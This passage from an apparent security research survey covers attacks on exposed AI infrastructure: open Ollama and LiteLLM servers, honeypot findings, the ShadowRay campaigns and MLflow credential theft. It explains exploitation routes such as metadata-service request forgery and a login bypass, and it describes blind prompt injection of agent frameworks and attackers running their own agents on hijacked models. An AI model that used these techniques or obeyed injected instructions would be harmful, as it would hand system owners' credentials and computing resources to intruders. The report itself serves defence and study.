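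The study's evidence about open endpoints is mostly about Ollama. If each product's response rate applied to all its entries, Ollama would account for about 94% of the services that responded. Three chat interfaces, Open WebUI, Jan and NextChat, contribute 91,570 of the 320,102 services, but fewer than 1.4% of the sampled services for each responded. Another 24,531 are installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming environment that may not be used to serve a model at all.

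### Traces of earlier visitors

When someone downloads or creates a model on an Ollama server, the model's name appears in the server's model list. A researcher can therefore check the list for signs that strangers have used the server, without testing whether they could. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers in its scan, or 54.8%.

On 3,091 servers, the list contained names that looked like markers, some of which included the server's own IP address. Another sign of outside access was a model downloaded from a bare IP address, found on 1,817 servers. Such a download shows whoever controls that address that the server accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the owners had either not checked their lists or not recognised the entries as foreign.

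The 54.8% could be too low, because a visitor can delete the entry afterwards. It could also overstate harm to real users, since a decoy would collect the same traces. On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to files, including password files, but Cornelißen notes that this doesn't prove anyone obtained the files' contents.

On 79% of the servers, the model list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Strangers could have run up charges there only if the server's owner had signed in. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not establish how many owners had signed in.

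### Growth in 2026

Censys's most recent figures suggest rapid growth. Pogorelec reports that the number of IP addresses exposing AI-related software rose 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. Censys measured both totals, so they are easier to compare than counts from different scanners.

Much of this software does not serve models, however. The July total includes 113,926 addresses running n8n, which people use to automate work between online services and now also to connect AI agents. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran one with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher in severity. Like Wang and colleagues' 45.6% for language-model services, this figure comes from matching versions to known flaws and has the same limits.

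OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, grew even faster. Censys saw two exposed control panels on 11 January 2026, six days after the first release with a control panel, and 85,478 on 7 April. If the July total includes OpenClaw and the number of panels stayed the same after April, OpenClaw would account for most of the 63% increase over the nine months, about 82% of it. An exposed panel may also require a login, so the growth in exposed endpoints could be much larger than the growth in open ones.

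### LiteLLM gateways with the example key

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a test by the cloud-security company Wiz in which 9.6% of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example master key from the manual or required no key at all. The researchers had to try a credential on other people's servers, which goes further than sending a request without one.

According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), Wiz found the exposed gateways through Shodan in February 2026. Of these, 294 (9.6%) had either no key or the example key. The 191 with no key would have accepted any request. The other 103 still used the example key, so a researcher who sent only requests without credentials would have missed them.

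Operators can fix both mistakes by setting a new master key, which also turns authentication on and doesn't require a software update. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights. LiteLLM's setup guide still used the example key on 9 September 2026, next to an instruction to replace it before any real use.

Wiz contacted every gateway it had found, so the 9.6% does not have the kind of sampling error in Hou and colleagues' study. It may still include honeypots, which are likely to accept a well-known key. When Wiz repeated the search in August, it found more than 85,000 gateways but judged that most were honeypots or test systems. The number of listings had grown 27-fold in six months, and Wiz could not use the new count to update the 9.6%.

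### What an intruder could reach through a gateway

Someone with the master key can read the stored API keys for every model provider and see the prompts and answers that pass through the gateway. Wiz researchers demonstrated two ways such a person could also take over the machine and the cloud account it runs in.

One flaw involved guardrails, the checks that a gateway applies to prompts and answers. LiteLLM lets administrators write these checks in Python, and the server runs the code. In Wiz's test, the code ran with full rights inside the gateway's container. Wiz emphasised this complete control, whereas LiteLLM's developers rated the flaw's severity at only 2.1 out of 10 because an attacker needs an administrator account. That score suits a carefully configured gateway, but it is badly misleading for the 294 gateways that Wiz found with the example key, because anyone who has read the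 manual has administrator rights on them.

The second route used a feature that forwards requests to any address the administrator chooses. LiteLLM did not check whether that address was internal, so the researchers pointed the feature at the cloud provider's metadata service and obtained the machine's cloud credentials. A newer version of the metadata service, designed to resist such requests, did not stop them. An intruder's next steps would depend on the permissions the operator had given that machine. The Hacker News found no report of anyone doing this to a real organisation.

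LiteLLM's developers have not changed the forwarding feature, because they assume administrators are trustworthy. Their security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a configuration mistake, such as leaving the master key unset. Anyscale took a similar position on Ray.

### The flawed session check

Wiz also found a flaw that affected gateways with a good master key. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP endpoint had its own login code, which was supposed to accept either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub.

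When a token was not a valid LiteLLM key, the code treated it as a token for an outside service without checking that it was one. It created a session with an empty identity and continued as though the caller had logged in, so a meaningless token worked as well as a real one. The caller could then use any tool that the operator had made available to all users, including any that could query a database. A gateway with no shared tools exposed much less.

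INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) records the flaw in versions before 1.84.0 and rates its severity 8.8. Wiz confirmed that hundreds of exposed gateways were vulnerable, and attackers have since exploited the flaw. Replacing the master key would not have helped, because the attack didn't use it, so operators had to install the fixed version. Since some gateways with a strong key were still open to strangers, 9.6% probably underestimates the share of gateways a stranger could have used. Shriki does not report how many of the vulnerable gateways were among the 294, so adding the two groups could count some gateways twice.

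## Decoy servers: what attackers do and how quickly

Scans can count the servers open to strangers but show little about what strangers do there, so researchers run honeypots that imitate model servers. A honeypot has no real users, so its visitors are attackers, researchers or commercial scanning services, and it is often hard to tell which.

### How a decoy imitates a model server

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a decoy that imitates Ollama. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy, InferD, imitates 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM, MLflow and LiteLLM. Neither decoy contains a model. When a visitor asks for the list of models or sends a prompt, the decoy returns a reply the researchers wrote in advance. InferD has 40 to 60 such replies for each text-generation endpoint and varies small details so that identical requests don't get identical answers. If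 a visitor tells InferD to download a model or run a program, it records the request and pretends to comply.

Speed can give a decoy away, because a prepared reply takes milliseconds and a real model takes seconds. Elzer and colleagues therefore timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays. Ollure waits two to three seconds before answering a prompt, and almost a minute longer if the visitor names a model that is supposedly not in memory.

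A real model would be more convincing, but it would cost money to run and strangers could use it to cause harm. InferD's operating system also blocks all new outgoing connections, so a visitor could not use the decoy to reach other machines even if its code had a bug.

The drawback of this safety is that a visitor can expose the decoy by asking a question with a checkable answer. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority to try this. Elzer and colleagues' data suggest that it is common, since about 60% of the requests to Ollure's main text-generation endpoint (31,639 of 52,994) were simple sums. Most senders probably just wanted to confirm that a model was running, but a fixed reply would still have failed their test.

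Elzer and colleagues ran two versions of Ollure. The simpler one gives only fixed replies, while the more advanced one can do arithmetic, repeat a word on request and keep track of the models each visitor has added. The simpler version received 203,303 requests and the advanced version 87,584, from about the same number of addresses. The researchers attribute the difference to automated retries and repeated probing. Poor replies may therefore increase the number of requests a decoy receives.

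### What visitors did on the Ollama decoys

Elzer and colleagues placed one decoy of each version with the cloud company DigitalOcean in Frankfurt and one of each on their university's network. The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses in the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

| What visitors tried to do | Cloud | University | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
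| Read the model list, version or similar details | 175,984 | 54,857 | 79.4% |
| Send text to a model | 43,430 | 12,633 | 19.3% |
| Download, upload, create or delete a model | 3,874 | 109 | 1.4% |
| Total | 223,288 | 67,599 | |

The cloud decoys received 3.3 times as many requests as the university ones. However, one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy of the simpler version, which must have been the cloud one because its university counterpart received only 47,134 requests in total. Without that address, the ratio falls to about 2.4. Visitors read details and sent text in similar proportions on both networks, but nearly all the attempts to change models were on the cloud. Most of these attempts were download requests from 32 addresses to one decoy, so they may reflect a few operators' habits rather than a general preference for cloud servers. The two university decoys together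 still received about 800 requests a day.

The 19.3% figure overstates how many visitors wanted free use of a model. About three quarters of the prompts were greetings, sums, or requests to repeat a word or reverse a string. Only 51 asked for code, and 19 asked for harmful content such as drug recipes. Some visitors may have left because the decoy's answers were useless.

Clear attempts at exploitation were rarer still. At least 96 requests put a file path or web address where a model name belonged. Some targeted a known flaw that reveals files on the server, and others were attempts to make the server fetch its own cloud credentials. A few visitors hid cryptocurrency-mining scripts in the description of a new model, and 27 requests planted a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. One source on a Russian network tried many flaws in turn and labelled its attempts with CVE numbers, some of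 which don't exist.

Visitors created models far more often than they deleted them. This is consistent with Rapid7's scan, which found that strangers' entries were still in the model lists of real servers months later.

### Running an agent on somebody else's model

Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack a third party, but the decoys gave prepared replies, which would have been little help in an attack. The security company Zenity did see its own decoys used this way. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* explains that an attacker can run an AI agent on their own computer and set it to use the exposed server as its model. The attacker usually sends a short greeting to check that the server answers, then sends the agent's full instructions and list of tools. This requires no software flaw, so it works just as well on a fully patched open endpoint.

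Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes two cases. In one, an intruder directed Strix, an agent that tests websites for weaknesses, at a French online shop and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. In the other, somebody using OpenAI's coding agent Codex accidentally sent their session through a decoy, revealing a program for finding exposed LiteLLM gateways and its results.

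According to mrdecentralize, in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a marketplace resold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Such resale might explain why 172 prompts in Elzer and colleagues' data came with instructions to pose as one of two more capable models. A seller could use these instructions to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, although the researchers don't offer this explanation.

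### Researchers among the visitors

GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, also ran Ollama decoys. Its *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. They sent harmless questions addressed to dozens of models, apparently looking for gateways that would give free access to paid ones. GreyNoise considers this the work of a professional attacker, because both addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws.

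GreyNoise attributes a separate campaign, from 62 addresses in 27 countries, to people who were probably security researchers or bug-bounty hunters. They tried to exploit a weakness by making servers contact an outside address, whereas the suspected criminals only asked questions. Requests therefore don't reliably show a visitor's intentions, and the total number of sessions is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

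The other decoys also recorded mostly reconnaissance. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* counted tens of thousands of requests from hundreds of addresses between February and June 2026, and none of the requests carried an exploit.

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Of those addresses, 71% sent a single request, and many belonged to well-known scanning services. The other 29% sent about 93% of the traffic.

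A single decoy records only some of the people looking for exposed servers. Of the addresses that contacted Ollure, 65% visited one of the four decoys and only 8% visited all four. Hammouchi and Lenzini therefore present their deployment as a test of the tool and make no claims about attackers in general.

### A program for stealing credentials

InferD's most serious finding was that three addresses sent its imitation LiteLLM gateway 601 requests, each containing a program for stealing credentials. The senders tried to start the program through a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools. To run the test, the real gateway starts whatever program the caller specifies.

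On a real gateway, the program would have searched the machine's settings, configuration files and stored secrets for keys to model providers and other services. It would also have requested the machine's cloud credentials and used them to open the owner's password stores. It was designed to send back everything it found as part of the gateway's normal reply, so an operator who watched only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

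The researchers captured two versions of the program. The later one appeared after three days and could also search Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes clusters, so somebody was still developing it. All three addresses used the same unusual client name, which suggests shared software but not necessarily one attacker.

InferD also checks every request for planted credentials, which are fake keys that reveal a thief when used, but nobody used one. The credential-stealing program never ran on the decoy, so it could not collect them, and the researchers had not yet left fake keys in places where thieves look for leaked ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini add that the most skilled attackers are the most likely to recognise a decoy and leave. The result therefore does not show how often thieves use the keys they take from real servers.

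### Wiz's decoys for gateways and tool servers

Wiz, which tested exposed LiteLLM gateways for the example key, has also run decoy servers. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers LiteLLM, Ollama and several agent frameworks. It describes the methods attackers use but gives no totals, so it doesn't show how common each method is.

Attackers tried the same connection-testing feature on Wiz's LiteLLM decoys, this time to install a program that mines cryptocurrency. The program also sent back a valid reply, so the connection test would appear to succeed. Hammouchi and Lenzini wrote that the requests they captured matched no single known CVE at the time. Wiz identifies the weakness as CVE-2026-42271, which CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in June 2026. Two teams saw the same technique on different decoys, so neither result is likely to be a fluke. Attackers have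 probably used it on real servers too, since Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes target* (2026) names this flaw as part of the likely way into a compromised LiteLLM gateway.

Wiz could also see what intruders did after they got in, which InferD's design does not allow. The intruders knew the software they were attacking. On LiteLLM, they read the master key from the running program's memory, since an ordinary disk search would not have found it. They also tried the example key from the manual and asked the model to identify itself, presumably to judge whether the access was worth stealing. On another decoy, an intruder hid mining software in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of the coding tool Claude Code.

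Wiz also reports attacks on agent frameworks through *blind prompt injection*. The attacker sends an agent instructions to contact an address the attacker controls. If the agent does so, the attacker knows that it obeys such commands, even without seeing its answer. The evidence for this method is less direct, because Wiz did not capture the prompts but inferred their likely content from the programs that ran afterwards.

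Attackers may have become more interested in servers that offer tools through MCP since 2025. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports GreyNoise's conclusion that attackers were not deliberately targeting such servers as a class. By late January 2026, according to mrdecentralize, about 60% of the traffic to Pillar Security's decoys was reconnaissance for MCP servers. The two companies used different decoys, so the contrast is only weak evidence of a change.

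### From exposure to the first probe

An operator who opens a server to the internet should expect the first probe within hours. Hammouchi and Lenzini did not advertise InferD, yet its first visitors arrived within hours, though the researchers don't give an exact figure. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* also says "within hours", but it refers to exploitation attempts and counts from when an endpoint appears in the results of a scanning service such as Shodan.

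Both estimates are rough. The first visitor may well be a harmless scanning service, but such services publish what they find. Fewer than half of Ollure's visitors requested the front page. Elzer and colleagues think this may be because some had already found the server in an index. Once a server with no login is listed, anyone who searches the index can start using it, so an operator who plans to add a login next week may be too late.

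### From disclosure to the first attempted exploit

Reports that attackers exploit new flaws in AI software in under 24 hours rest largely on four cases from 2026, and Sysdig measured all four. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) covers Langflow, its *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) covers marimo, and its report on LMDeploy's image loader is the source of the 12-hour figure given earlier. Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, describes the PraisonAI case in *CVE-2026-44338*.

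| Software | Advisory published | Time to first attempt | What visitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, for building AI workflows | 17 March | About 20 hours | Ran a test command; later visitors took credentials |
| marimo, a programming notebook | 8 April | 9 hours 41 minutes | Opened a command line and read fake cloud keys |
| LMDeploy, an inference engine | 21 April | 12 hours 31 minutes | Looked for cloud credentials and internal services |
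| PraisonAI, for running AI agents | 11 May | 3 hours 44 minutes | Confirmed that the login was missing, then left |

Only LMDeploy is an inference engine, and its figure depends on which advisory date is used. Sysdig counts from when the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. An advisory had already appeared in the project's repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the first attempt. Sysdig ignores the earlier date because people can't easily search repository advisories. That is reasonable for measuring how much warning most operators had, but an attacker who followed the project closely would have had much longer than 12 hours to prepare.

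Sysdig set up its Langflow, marimo and LMDeploy decoys only after the advisories came out, so it could have missed earlier attempts, and the true intervals may be shorter. But four fast cases can't establish what is typical. A flaw that nobody attacks for a month is unlikely to get its own article. Sysdig also sells software that detects attacks in progress, which is easier to sell if patching seems too slow.

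Few attackers exploited the flaws at first. In the first 12 hours after the marimo advisory, 125 addresses scanned or probed the decoys and one other address exploited the flaw. Six addresses attacked Langflow in 48 hours, but Sysdig suspects that four of them shared an operator and that the other two did too. An early attempt on a decoy therefore doesn't mean that attackers had reached every exposed server by then.

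The attempts also differed in how far they went. The PraisonAI scanner obtained a list of agents but never sent the request that would have run them. Clark interprets this as an automated check that marks a server for later use. The marimo intruder opened the file with the fake keys within three minutes of starting a session. None of these cases shows that anyone compromised a real server running the same software.

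Sysdig suspects that attackers use AI to turn advisories into working exploits, since no public attack code existed for Langflow, marimo or LMDeploy at the time. That is possible, but the marimo attack needed little skill. The endpoint named in the advisory gave anyone a command line without a login, so an attacker only had to connect to it. Sysdig judged that a person typed most of the commands that followed.

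Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days. An operator who took that long would have been late in all four cases. Software that searches for CVE numbers would not have helped marimo's users, because the flaw had no number when the attack began. Wiz says that attackers often start work as soon as a fix appears in public code, before anyone assigns a CVE, but it doesn't say how often it has seen this. If that is right, an unannounced fix, such as Ollama's for its memory leak, gives attackers a head start.

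## Incident reports: what happened on compromised systems

Reports on real break-ins can show what attackers take from a working system, which a decoy can't do because it holds nothing of value. But investigators usually see only part of what happened. A cloud provider may have records of the programs that ran on a customer's machine, while an outside researcher may have only the traces an intruder left in public view.

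### Mining on Kubeflow clusters

An early case involved Kubeflow, a toolkit for running machine-learning work on Kubernetes. In April 2020 Microsoft's security staff noticed that somebody was deploying the same suspicious container image on many clusters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of cryptomining attacks targeting Kubeflow on Kubernetes* (2020), the image contained XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. Mining on someone else's machine earns the attacker money while the owner pays for the computing time.

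Cybersecurity Help's *New cryptomining campaign targets ML-focused Kubernetes clusters* quotes Microsoft researcher Yossi Weizman, who said the campaign attacked tens of clusters. He explained that machines used for machine learning attract miners because they are often powerful and sometimes have GPUs. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) mentions that the company's security service monitored thousands of clusters, so the attackers reached only a small share of them. Many of the rest probably did not run Kubeflow.

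The attackers got in through Kubeflow installations that were reachable from the internet. SiliconANGLE attributes the problem to changed settings, so installing updates would not have prevented it.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

Four years later, attackers used Ray clusters in the same way. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* dates Oligo Security's disclosure of the attacks to 26 March 2024. The intruders had found Ray dashboards on the internet and run their own programs through the job interface, which had no login and no available fix.

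The dashboard also displays the history of past jobs, so Oligo Security could read many of the intruders' commands. The intruders had downloaded cryptocurrency miners and opened *reverse shells*, which are connections from the victim's machine that let an intruder run further commands. On some machines they had read the file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords. Intruders can often recover weak passwords from their hashes.

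The researchers also found many credentials on the compromised machines:

- keys for OpenAI and the messaging service Slack;
- keys for the payment company Stripe, with which a thief could have drained accounts;
- passwords for working databases;
- SSH keys, which open remote connections to other machines;
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, some of which allowed the holder to replace a company's published models.

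For most of these, Oligo Security describes what attackers could have done but doesn't show that they did it. The password hashes are the clearest exception. An operator would still have had to replace every key, because any intruder on the machine could have read them.

The main evidence for the start date is the oldest reverse shell the researchers found, from 5 September 2023. That was shortly after Bishop Fox privately reported the missing login and about two months before Anyscale responded in public. The attackers could have found it without a report, because submitting jobs is a normal use of Ray. Oligo Security says the attacks had lasted at least seven months, but 5 September to 26 March is slightly less. The first miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, so there is less evidence for the autumn than for the final weeks.

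The report refers to thousands of compromised servers in one place and hundreds of compromised clusters in another. Both counts may be right, since a cluster usually contains several machines.

Oligo Security also claimed to have observed the first known attacks on AI workloads through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure. The Kubeflow attacks came earlier, so the claim holds only if an exposed Kubeflow installation does not count as a vulnerability. But the weakness in Ray was also an exposed service without a login, and the clearest difference between the two is that Ray's weakness had a CVE.

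### The second ShadowRay campaign

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo reported a new campaign against the same job interface. They attribute it to different attackers, chiefly a group using the name IronErn440. They found the activity early that month and think it could have begun in September 2024.

The attackers first sent dashboards a small test job that made the cluster contact an address they controlled. Each contact confirmed that a cluster accepted jobs without authentication. They then submitted the main program. If it failed, the dashboard showed the error message, so they could correct the program and try again.

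The attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread within a cluster. The scheduler normally decides which machine runs a job, but a user can also choose a particular machine. The attackers' program obtained a list of all the working machines and sent a copy of the malware to each. On an ordinary network, an intruder often has to find a way into each further machine, but Ray distributed the malware as it would any user's program. A firewall around the whole cluster would not have stopped this step once the attackers were inside.

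Another program counted the cluster's processors and GPUs and requested about 60% of them for mining. The owner might mistake the resulting slowdown for normal demand. The limit seems to apply to the share of the cluster used, not to the load on each machine, because Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw processors running at 99% or 100%. About 60% of one cluster of more than a thousand machines was fully occupied. Checking the load on individual machines could therefore reveal mining that is not obvious from the cluster's average load.

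GPU mining was harder to see. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity although 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use, because the miner ran as a separate process that Ray did not measure. The attackers also gave their programs the names of ordinary Linux services.

The attackers' scripts stopped other groups' miners and blocked connections to rival mining pools, which combine many miners' computing power and share the income. An operator who found one miner therefore could not assume that only one group had been on the machine.

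Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also extracted a company's production database password, which gave full administrator access, from job settings and configuration files. The researchers found cloud credentials on other compromised machines, but their report is less clear about whether anyone copied those.

Infected clusters also sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this self-propagating, but in their step-by-step account the attackers receive the test results and send the main program themselves. The attackers may have automated that step. They also installed a tool that overwhelms other servers with connections and aimed it at a port that mining pools commonly use, perhaps to disrupt competitors.

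### Takedowns and updates

Infected machines checked a GitLab repository every 15 minutes for new versions of the malware. GitLab removed the repository and the account on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported them. By 10 November the attackers had set up a replacement on GitHub. GitHub blocked the attackers' account on 17 November, but they opened another within two hours.

The takedowns interrupted the supply of new malware but did not add authentication to the clusters, so the attackers could infect the same machines again through the open job interface. During the GitHub phase, they rose to first place among more than 100 miners in one mining pool, so the first takedown had evidently not stopped them.

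Updating to Ray 2.52.0, released that month, stopped the attack only if the operator also turned on its token authentication. If the attackers had already entered a cluster, the operator also had to remove the scheduled update task and the SSH keys they had added, because deleting only the miner would have left the attackers a way back in.

### Attacks on a second Ray flaw

Attackers have also exploited CVE-2025-62593, the flaw that let a malicious web page pass commands to Ray on a developer's own computer.

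*U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported CISA's listing of the flaw on 18 August 2026, about nine months after version 2.52.0 fixed it. The article at one point misidentifies the flaw as one in LoadMaster, an unrelated product, but its technical description is of Ray.

A catalogue entry is good evidence that somebody has exploited a flaw, but it doesn't include the number of victims or what they lost. The attack on developers' browsers is therefore far less publicly documented than ShadowRay. It would also leave fewer traces for outsiders to find, since a laptop that isn't exposed to the internet has no public dashboard.

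### Cloud credentials taken through MLflow

The MLflow attacks of August 2026 used a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-64849. When something changes, such as a user registering a new version of a model, MLflow can notify another program with a *webhook*, a message sent to a web address the user has chosen. MLflow also has an endpoint that sends a test message and returns the reply, so that users can check their settings.

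MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record, explains what went wrong. MLflow checked that the chosen address was not an internal one, but then followed *redirects*, replies that send a program on to a different address, without checking the new destination. An attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker gave MLflow the address of an outside server they controlled, which passed the check.
2. That server redirected MLflow to the cloud provider's metadata service.
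3. MLflow requested the machine's credentials from the service, which answered because the request came from the machine itself.
4. MLflow returned the answer to the attacker as the result of the test.

The flaw also allowed a form of DNS rebinding. MLflow looked up the server's name once to check its address and again to send the message, so an attacker could change the address in between.

According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, the default MLflow server let callers use these webhook functions without logging in. The developers added the address check in version 3.10.0, but attackers could bypass it in every version before 3.15.0. Updating fixed the flaw but did not revoke credentials that an attacker had already copied. What an attacker could do with them depended on the machine's permissions in the cloud account.

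The security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the CVE's assignment. According to MITRE, GitHub reserved the number on 20 July and published the record on 17 August, so watchTowr probably meant publication. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue two days later and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the update.

CISA's listing supports watchTowr's report of ongoing attacks. It does not show how many organisations lost credentials or whether the attackers then entered those organisations' cloud accounts.

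### A compromised LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft (2026) describes the compromise of a single LiteLLM gateway in more detail. The intruders first read the running gateway's settings, which contained keys for model providers, the master key, and the database address and password. They sent this information to their own server, trying several download tools in case one was missing or blocked.

The attackers then installed a disguised program, looked for rival miners and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They used the stolen password to connect to the gateway's database and copy its records of models and *virtual keys*, which LiteLLM issues to its own users. Finally, they added an SSH key so they could return.

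Replacing the master key would not have invalidated the model providers' keys, and replacing all of these keys would not have removed the SSH key. To clean up, the operator would have had to rebuild the machine and replace the database password, the providers' keys and the virtual keys. The virtual keys belonged to the gateway's users, who would have had to update their own programs too.

Microsoft says the attackers probably got in through two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in caller start programs through LiteLLM's connection test, and CVE-2026-48710 can remove the need to log in. Attackers also tried CVE-2026-42271 on Wiz's decoys.

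OSTIF, which arranges security audits of open-source software, reports in *BADHOST* (2026) that the second flaw is in Starlette, a Python library for handling web requests, and not in LiteLLM's own code. Security researchers at X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing vLLM, which also uses Starlette.

A web request contains a path, which identifies the endpoint, and a *Host header*, which names the server the caller wants. Starlette combined the two into one address without checking that the Host header was valid, then split the address again. A caller could insert a character in the header that moved the boundary between the two parts. The access check might then test the path of a public page while another part of the program carried out a request to a protected one.

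Starlette's maintainer fixed the library in version 1.0.1. LiteLLM's access check relied on the rebuilt address, so its developers also had to correct their own code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) lists this as a separate LiteLLM flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0. The same weakness therefore has one CVE for the library and another for a program that used it unsafely, and an operator who searched only for LiteLLM's vulnerabilities would have missed the library's CVE.

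OSTIF and GitLab disagree about how many servers were at risk, and neither gives a count. OSTIF warns that a very large number of Python-based language-model servers were at risk and complains that operators were slow to update. GitLab scores the LiteLLM flaw 10 out of 10 but says most installations are unaffected, because a reverse proxy or similar service in front of the gateway usually rejects the malformed header. LiteLLM servers connected directly to the internet were the most likely to be vulnerable and the easiest for attackers to find.

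Microsoft is confident that the intruders came in through the exposed gateway but has not proved that they used these two flaws. Its main evidence is that the gateway process started the malicious programs. The process would also have started them if the intruders had logged in with the example master key from the manual and used only the first flaw. Wiz's test of exposed gateways makes that a realistic alternative, so the case is firmer evidence of what the attackers did after entering than of how they entered.

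Attackers can compromise a machine that runs LiteLLM without entering through LiteLLM. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a rented Amazon machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" on which the security company Darktrace detected mining on 12 June 2026. The article calls the abuse ordinary and the method familiar in cloud attacks, but the customer's loss could have been unusually large because the machine also had permission to use Amazon's paid model service.

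*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two flaws, found by Check Point, that any account holder could use to take over a LiteLLM gateway older than version 1.83.9. The article reports no attacks using these flaws, so they are a reason to update rather than recorded incidents.

### Intruders in RAGFlow and Kestra

In the same report, Microsoft investigated two other pieces of AI software. RAGFlow lets a language model search an organisation's documents, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks.

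In the RAGFlow case, somebody first made the server contact an outside address, apparently as a test. Several days later, intruders ran code on the server and changed the program to send them a copy of each new provider key an administrator entered. The program otherwise worked normally. Replacing stolen keys, the usual advice, would not have helped if an administrator had entered the new keys in the same installation, because the intruders would have received those too.

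Microsoft found no sign of mining there. It could not identify the flaw that let the intruders run code, but it listed several published RAGFlow vulnerabilities as possibilities.

The Kestra intruders mined cryptocurrency. Microsoft believes they used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that lets attackers bypass Kestra's login, and then created a task that ran their commands. Kestra ran in a container but had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that ran the containers on that machine. The intruders could use this channel to read the settings of other containers, including any passwords stored there.

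A few days passed between the RAGFlow test and the later intrusion, which suggests that operators can sometimes act in time. But in this case they would have had to notice one unexpected outgoing connection from a program that regularly makes legitimate ones.

### Resale of access to models

Other attackers sell access to models without taking over the machine. Techzine reports that in an operation Pillar Security named Bizarre Bazaar, one group of machines searched for exposed endpoints, another tested whether they worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access to customers. A customer may therefore use a stolen model without ever contacting the server's owner or knowing which server it runs on.

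Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys, an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of observation. The sessions show that people looked for and tested model servers, but they don't measure how much access to real servers the marketplace sold or how much that access cost the owners.

Pillar Security advises operators to require authentication on every model endpoint and argues that this eliminates opportunistic attacks by sellers of this kind. Authentication would certainly remove the easiest targets, but a seller could still get into an otherwise unpatched server by using stolen keys or exploiting a flawed login check.

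### The cases compared

| Case | Weakness | Did a patch exist? | What attackers took | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow, 2020 | Installations reachable from the internet | None needed; operators had to change the settings | Computing time | Microsoft |
| First ShadowRay campaign, 2023–24 | Ray's job interface had no login | No | Computing time and password hashes | Oligo Security |
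| Second ShadowRay campaign, 2025 | The same | Not at first; an optional login arrived in November 2025 | Computing time and a database password | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| Ray browser flaw, listed in 2026 | Ray accepted commands from malicious web pages | Yes, version 2.52.0 | No public details | CISA |
| MLflow, 2026 | Request forgery through webhooks | Yes, version 3.15.0 | Cloud credentials | watchTowr |
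| LiteLLM gateway, 2026 | Probably a command flaw and a login bypass | Yes, by the time of the report | Provider keys, database records and computing time | Microsoft |
| RAGFlow, 2026 | Unidentified | Unknown | Provider keys | Microsoft |
| Kestra, 2026 | Probably a login bypass | Unconfirmed | Secrets and computing time | Microsoft |
| Bizarre Bazaar, 2025–26 | Endpoints without a login | None needed; operators had to require a login | Access to models | Pillar Security |

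Prompt updates alone would not have kept attackers out in the Kubeflow case, either ShadowRay campaign or the resale of access. They would have prevented exploitation of MLflow and Ray's browser flaw if operators had installed them before the attack. The LiteLLM case probably depended on both an outsider being able to reach the gateway and the gateway running vulnerable code.

### Whether attackers stole model weights

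None of these reports documents the theft of proprietary model weights. The closest case is ShadowRay, in which intruders could have reached companies' own models. Lumelsky and Elbaz found such models on some compromised machines and write that attackers "could steal them". One server had access to a shared drive with 240 GB of source code, models and datasets.

Other accounts go further than the original reporting. Wiz's short summary of the second campaign lists proprietary models among what the attackers exfiltrated. For the first campaign, OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) includes AI models among the stolen data, but that text is labelled as AI-generated, and Oligo Security had written only that an attacker could steal models. Neither summary presents new evidence of model theft, so they don't confirm it.

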